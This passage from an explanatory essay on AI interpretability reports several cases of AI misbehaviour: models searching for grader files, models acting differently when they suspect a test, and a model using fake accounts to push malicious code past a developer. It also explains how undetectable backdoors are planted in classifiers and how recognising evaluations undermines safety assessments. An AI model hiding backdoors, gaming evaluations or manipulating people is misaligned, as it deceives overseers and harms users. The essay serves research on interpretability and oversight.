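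Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method with both of these properties can do no better than guessing on some basic questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Two models with a single input show why. Suppose the input $x$ is a credit score, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's score is 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires the credit score's attribution to be 1 in both models. But a slightly better credit score would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

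Anyone who sees only the attribution has to treat the two models alike. If they answer "raising it helps" with probability $p$, they are right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours near the applicant, by bending the function somewhere between the applicant and the baseline until the attributions agree. In the language of statistical tests, the result is

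$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of a correct answer for the two kinds of model. Tossing a coin also achieves a sum of 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes points outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks do.

The scores still answer such questions correctly for linear models, and even among complicated networks the worst cases might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the immediate neighbourhood of an input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, all the methods were close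 to guessing. This is the only theorem here for which someone has directly tested the objection that trained networks are not worst cases, and the results count against it. The image experiments are weaker evidence because they tested questions about single pixels, which seldom matter much to a person who wants an explanation.

A better way to find out whether an output depends on an input is to vary the input and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input does, and the user wants to detect output changes of more than 1% when the input moves by up to 5%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, $n$ random tries detect a dependence with probability at least $1 - 0.6^n$, which is 92% after five tries, and they never give a false positive. For ten inputs that may vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers calculate that about 20,000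 tries give a 90% chance of detection. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so at the same rate 20 inputs would need about 200 million. Direct testing therefore works well for questions about a few inputs, but it fails in high dimensions for the same reason that training examples there have no close neighbours.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with ranking inputs by importance when some are nearly copies of one another. Suppose a dataset lists people's height in both inches and centimetres. One network may rely mostly on the inches and another, trained on the same data and equally accurate, on the centimetres. A faithful ranking has to put inches first for one network and centimetres first for the other, so it is not stable across networks. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two unranked, which makes it incomplete. The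 core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. Reporting a tie loses little for most purposes, and the theorem doesn't prevent an accurate ranking for one particular network.

### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

A network can also be made hard to understand on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a loan classifier for a bank and wants to be able to get certain loans approved later. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. One construction adds to any classifier a check for a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only submit inputs will not find any on which the altered classifier differs from the original,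 but the holder of the key can get the answer they want on almost any application by changing it imperceptibly.

A second, geometric construction works even against someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose hidden weights are random and stay fixed during training. In the version for ReLU networks, the company draws these weights so that the neurons' weight vectors vary slightly more along one secret direction than along the others. Someone who knows the direction can confirm this with a short calculation, but anyone else has to distinguish a slightly stretched cloud of points in a high-dimensional space from a round one. The proof shows that an efficient way to do this would also solve a version of CLIQUE that computer scientists believe is hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones.

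This is the strongest evidence that high-dimensional geometry can itself make a network opaque. Here even a computer cannot find the structure efficiently unless someone gives it the direction. But the theorem assumes that someone plants the direction deliberately, so it does not show that ordinary training hides anything in this way. The construction that withstands full inspection also covers only particular kinds of simple network. A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that adds random noise to each input, which works if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

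An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, the training procedure is a method for learning the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get the same result, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and no attack was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The theorem assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part, and it does not help anyone notice that a backdoor exists.

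### From "no exact explanation" to "no useful explanation"

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents two impossibility results. Advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs could give. The paper sets a very high standard for explanation, since it defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation of certain decisions that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020).

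If an explanation must be an exact description, a counting argument shows that most functions have no short explanation. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs covers 1,048,576 combinations, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, can contain at most $2^{24{,}000}$ different texts. Since one text cannot exactly describe two different functions, almost none of these functions has an exact description that fits on a page.

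Training does not pick functions at random, however. The function that answers "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are on has just as long a table of answers, but one sentence describes it exactly. An explanation can also be useful without being exact. Suppose a function follows that rule except in a random 1% of cases. Listing the exceptions would take about 85,000 bits, more than three of those pages, but the rule alone would give the right answer 99% of the time. Yampolskiy's conclusion about perfect explanations may well hold for large networks, but people might still be able to explain them well enough to predict or correct much of what they do.

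How much the missing 1% matters depends on the purpose. An approximate account is enough for a hospital that wants to know why a model usually misreads one kind of scan. It is not enough for someone who has to guarantee that a model will never help with an attack, because a backdoor could lie entirely within that 1%, so for such guarantees it is fair to conclude that without an exact explanation there is no useful one.

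In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball uses a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to Yampolskiy's. He describes neural networks as emergent orders, like markets, crystals and brains, which arise without anyone designing them. He also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do takes at least as much work as running it. Wolfram suggests that machine learning succeeds by using such processes, so forcing networks to be understandable would make them less capable.

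Ball does not prove that networks are irreducible, and the fact that their behaviour emerges from training doesn't settle the question. Nobody designed the small network that learned to add modulo 113, but Nanda and colleagues explained most of what it does with school trigonometry. Crystals are emergent too, and physicists can explain a great deal about them. Irreducibility would also matter less for a network than for the weather, because anyone with the weights can run the network to see what it does. Ball's better evidence is Olah's remark that most features may be so rare that researchers will never be able to isolate them. That would limit how complete an explanation can be, but would not rule out good explanations of common behaviour.

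Ball concedes most of this. He objects to the perfect explanations he says regulators demand, and he expects engineers to make models "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they write that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and they blame a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. The work on line breaks in Claude is a counterexample to their first claim, at least on a small scale, because the researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to find characters that would disrupt it.

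## Attempts to predict behaviour from the inside

An explanation that fits what a network has already done may still be wrong. Predicting something new, as a study of line breaks in Claude did, is a harder test. Predictions from a network's internals are still rare, and most forecasts about language models come from measuring them from the outside.

### Forecasting the average but not the abilities

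The most reliable forecasts are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A later re-analysis changed the coefficients but kept the form. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4%. Ten times as many weights would raise that to about 15.1%. The formula does not predict which tokens would improve, and a gain this small could include learning to add or to write malicious code.

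Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights could do almost no arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. If a model has to get five digits right and gets each one right with probability $p$, the share of fully correct answers is $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that share goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Scoring each digit separately shows the steady rise in $p$ instead of a jump.

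This explains many of the curves, but people usually need the whole sum to be right, and a trend that looks smooth afterwards may not have been easy to extend beforehand. Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 gives its answer as a single token, yet its accuracy on unseen pairs still rose abruptly.

Developers still do not claim to have solved this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Looking inside a model can give some warning. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, followed the open model OLMo-2-7B through its training. The geometry of numbers, months and hours reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens. The ability to step through them, as in "three months after March",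 took until 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the subject, which is 4 or 30 times as much training. The ability may not follow at all, since GPT-2 has a circle of months but can hardly use it.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

A more specific forecast would be a prediction of which questions a model will get wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions for questions that combine two facts the model gets right separately. A model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail when asked what year the writer of *1984* was born.

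Lu and colleagues predicted that a model would fail more often when the representations of the two parts point in similar directions. They based this on the interference between features in superposition. In theory a perfect decoder could separate the features, but a decoder working with noisy activations makes larger errors when the features' directions are close.

To test this, they ran the two simple questions separately and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, in a middle layer. They then calculated a score for the combination:

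$$\text{CI} = \max_i \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \ne i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

where $S$ is the set of vectors involved and $a_i$ is one of them. With two vectors, this is just half the size of their cosine. The model never processes the combined question. Lu and colleagues kept only the cases in which it answered both simple questions correctly, so that a failure could not be due to a missing fact.

Raw activations gave the wrong result. Questions with the same format or the same kind of task cluster together in activation space, and the distances between clusters were much larger than the differences that mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that questions about books have cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 and failure rates of 80% and 90%, while questions about arithmetic have cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 and failure rates of 40% and 50%. Within each group, a larger cosine goes with more failures, but pooling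 the groups makes larger cosines seem to go with fewer failures, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each cluster's average activation from the activations in that cluster before measuring angles.

They then ranked the combined questions by how likely the model was to fail them, with the most likely first. A ranking's score is roughly the share of failures among the questions checked so far, averaged while working down the list. A random order scores the same as the model's overall failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1.

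| Model | Random order | Ranked by angle | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | 41% |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | 24% |

Without the correction for clusters, Llama's score was 0.778, slightly worse than a random order. The correlation between overlap and correct answers also changed sign, from −0.21 to 0.18.

The method also worked in a second task, recalling facts in other languages. The researchers took the model's activation for the English version of each question and measured its overlap with the directions along which activations vary most for text in the target language. They then ranked the questions by this overlap. The ranking doesn't require translated questions, so a company could use it to decide what to translate first when looking for errors. In Llama-3.2-3B it beat a random order in all ten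 languages, by the most in Dutch (0.419 against 0.219) and the least in Korean (0.769 against 0.710). In two other models it beat a random order in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, which learned from a lot of Chinese text and may recall some facts without going through English.

These are real predictions about inputs the model had not seen, but they are weak for any single question. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether Llama answers correctly. The correlation rises above 0.85 in magnitude when the researchers average over groups of questions, so the angles predict difficulty better for a group than for a single question. The method also needs some test results, because the researchers used 10% of the questions to choose the layer. For the first Llama model they identified the clusters by eye, though an automatic method worked for the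 others.

It is less clear that interference causes the failures. The vectors are whole activations, each of which mixes many features, and nobody changed an angle to see whether the answer improved. Lu and colleagues ruled out some other explanations in small transformers trained on made-up commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, the angles predicted failures better than how often the words occurred, separately or together. They also compared 75 networks trained on the same data with different random choices. If the angles reflect something particular to each network, a network's failures should be predicted best by the ranking based on its own angles. On average, that ranking beat about 41 of the 74 rankings from the other networks, compared with 37 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, which suggests that most of what the angles predict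 is common to every network trained on the same data. They did not run the comparison with word frequencies on the large models, whose training data are usually secret or too big to count.

### Building the geometry in

Researchers can also test their understanding of a shape by building it into a network and checking whether the network behaves as expected. Hong and colleagues did this during training, using the helix that earlier work had found in how networks represent numbers.

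They added a second term to the loss, which measures how far the network's representation of the numbers from 0 to 999 is from the target:

$$L_{\text{geo}} = 1 - \frac{\langle K_H, K_F\rangle}{\|K_H\|\,\|K_F\|}$$

$K_H$ is a table of the inner products between the network's activations for every pair of numbers, after subtracting the average activation, and $K_F$ is the same table for the points on the helix. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the whole shape does not change it, so the helix can be anywhere in the network's activation space as long as each number is in the right place relative to the others.

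The main experiment used a language model with 53 million weights, trained on 300 million tokens of text, 2% of which were addition problems. The helix term was active only from 5% to 40% of the way through training. Accuracy on additions that never appeared in training was 18% without the term and 70% with it. These figures are averages over training rather than final scores, so the gap partly reflects how quickly the models learned. None of the eight runs without the term reached 90% by the end, but with four times as much text they all did, and the gap in average accuracy fell to 16 points.

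The most useful control kept the helix but assigned its points to the wrong numbers. The extra term was just as strong and the target just as complicated, but average accuracy fell by about 2 points. In the matching comparison, the correct helix raised it by 62 points. The network therefore benefits from having each number in the right position, and extra pressure towards any regular shape is not enough. Unlike in the main experiment, the step size in this comparison was not tuned separately for each kind of run.

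Whether the helix helps also depends on the operation. Adding 7 turns every number through the same angle on a given circle, so one rule works for all of them. Multiplying by 7 moves different numbers by different amounts, with 1 moving forward six steps and 2 moving twelve. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B at two early stages of its training on a mixture of operations, the helix raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points on addition and subtraction and lowered it by 11 to 12 on multiplication.

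In another test, the researchers kept some three-digit numbers out of every addition problem. The model correctly added those from 700 to 999 at most 11% of the time. When the researchers put helix coordinates into the vectors for these numbers, it reached 99%. In seven of eight runs, when they gave one of these numbers the coordinates of another, the model answered 94–99% of the problems as if it had been given the other number. Few results in this field let researchers predict the effect of a change so exactly.

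But the helix mostly gave the model information about digits, which people already knew how to provide. The model's vocabulary treats each number up to 999 as a single token, so the model has to learn that 47 consists of four tens and seven units. When the researchers split numbers into digits, the model learned about as fast as with the best helix, and adding a helix then helped little. In fine-tuning tests on 36 subjects, only numbers and months showed robust gains from shapes that did not themselves contain the answers. The researchers also tried several targets for multiplication, and none helped. Designing a geometry works when people already know which one the calculation needs, and Hong and colleagues call finding it the open problem.

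### The case that interpretability has returned little

Critics of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's neurons and circuits, think it will not explain most of what models do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the best-known version of this argument in May 2025.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind could capture a leading model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is closer to a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. If so short a text were enough, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary of the main patterns will leave out rare cases, which often matter most in safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking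 molecules.

Past attempts to explain networks by looking inside them have had limited success. Pictures of what individual neurons detect proved hard to interpret. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of its layers with random numbers. In the language model BERT, a neuron's apparent meaning changed when researchers switched to a different set of texts. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find the parts responsible for one task, and those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

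In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and said they would give this work lower priority. They had tried to use SAE features to detect harmful intent in users' messages, and the features did worse than a simple baseline, a linear probe trained directly on the activations. This is strong evidence against using SAEs for a task where labelled examples exist, but weaker evidence against using them to search for something nobody has thought to label. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE to find the villain persona in GPT-4o, and researchers studying line breaks found the right approach with the help of ten SAE features after probes had failed.

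The compression argument counts against a complete explanation of a model, but not against an explanation of one behaviour. For example, Llama's addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, and a page is enough to describe what they do. The argument about the track record is harder to answer, because explaining addition convincingly has not yet made chatbots safer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It reads and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits. The ranking of failures by angle somewhat supports this approach, since the ranking uses whole activations and no circuits. But the reason for measuring angles came from work on superposition in toy networks, the kind of bottom-up research Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut back.

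Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind accepted much of the criticism in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now start from a safety problem, choose a task where they can measure success, and use the simplest method that works. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, partly by training networks in which most weights are zero.

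The two sides disagree about when to expect results. A pragmatic project can fail within weeks, so its claims are easy to check. An ambitious one might take years to produce practical results, so having none yet counts less against it, but critics have less to test in the meantime. Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 survey that it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that tests of behaviour miss.

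### What a developer can promise

Companies have to decide whether to release models before this debate is over. Anthropic's risk report on the models it had in July 2026 is an example of the reasoning behind such decisions, and it states its central claims in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects it everywhere and that Anthropic has missed. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Anthropic says each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments not all being wrong for the same reason. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the assessment and much of the experience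 with earlier models could be misleading.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

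A second review, in November, was based on much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That weakens the most reassuring argument in the first review, because an assurance that a model cannot do much harm becomes less useful as the model becomes more capable. An assurance based on knowing what the model would choose to do might last longer, but nobody can yet give one with confidence.

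### Models that suspect a test

Both kinds of assurance depend on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of such awareness of 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". What a model writes is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model correctly identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

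In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people or other AI systems catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

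This could distort a forecast. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it identifies its situation as a possible test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it identifies 96% of evaluations as possible tests, it will misbehave in 0.4% of them. If it identifies half of its real work the same way, it will misbehave in 5% of that work, more than twelve times the rate in the evaluations. However, a model may identify a possible test without changing its behaviour. And if it identified possible tests as often in real use as in evaluations, it would behave much the same in both.

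During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because models would do well in either case. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that the problem will become harder to detect as models get better at hiding what they recognise.

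Researchers can separate the explanations by changing the model's activations. If they can find the direction for "this is a test", they can steer against it and see whether the good behaviour remains. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour, so at least some good results in tests have depended on that awareness. But pushing activations along a direction can also cause behaviour that the unaltered model would never show.
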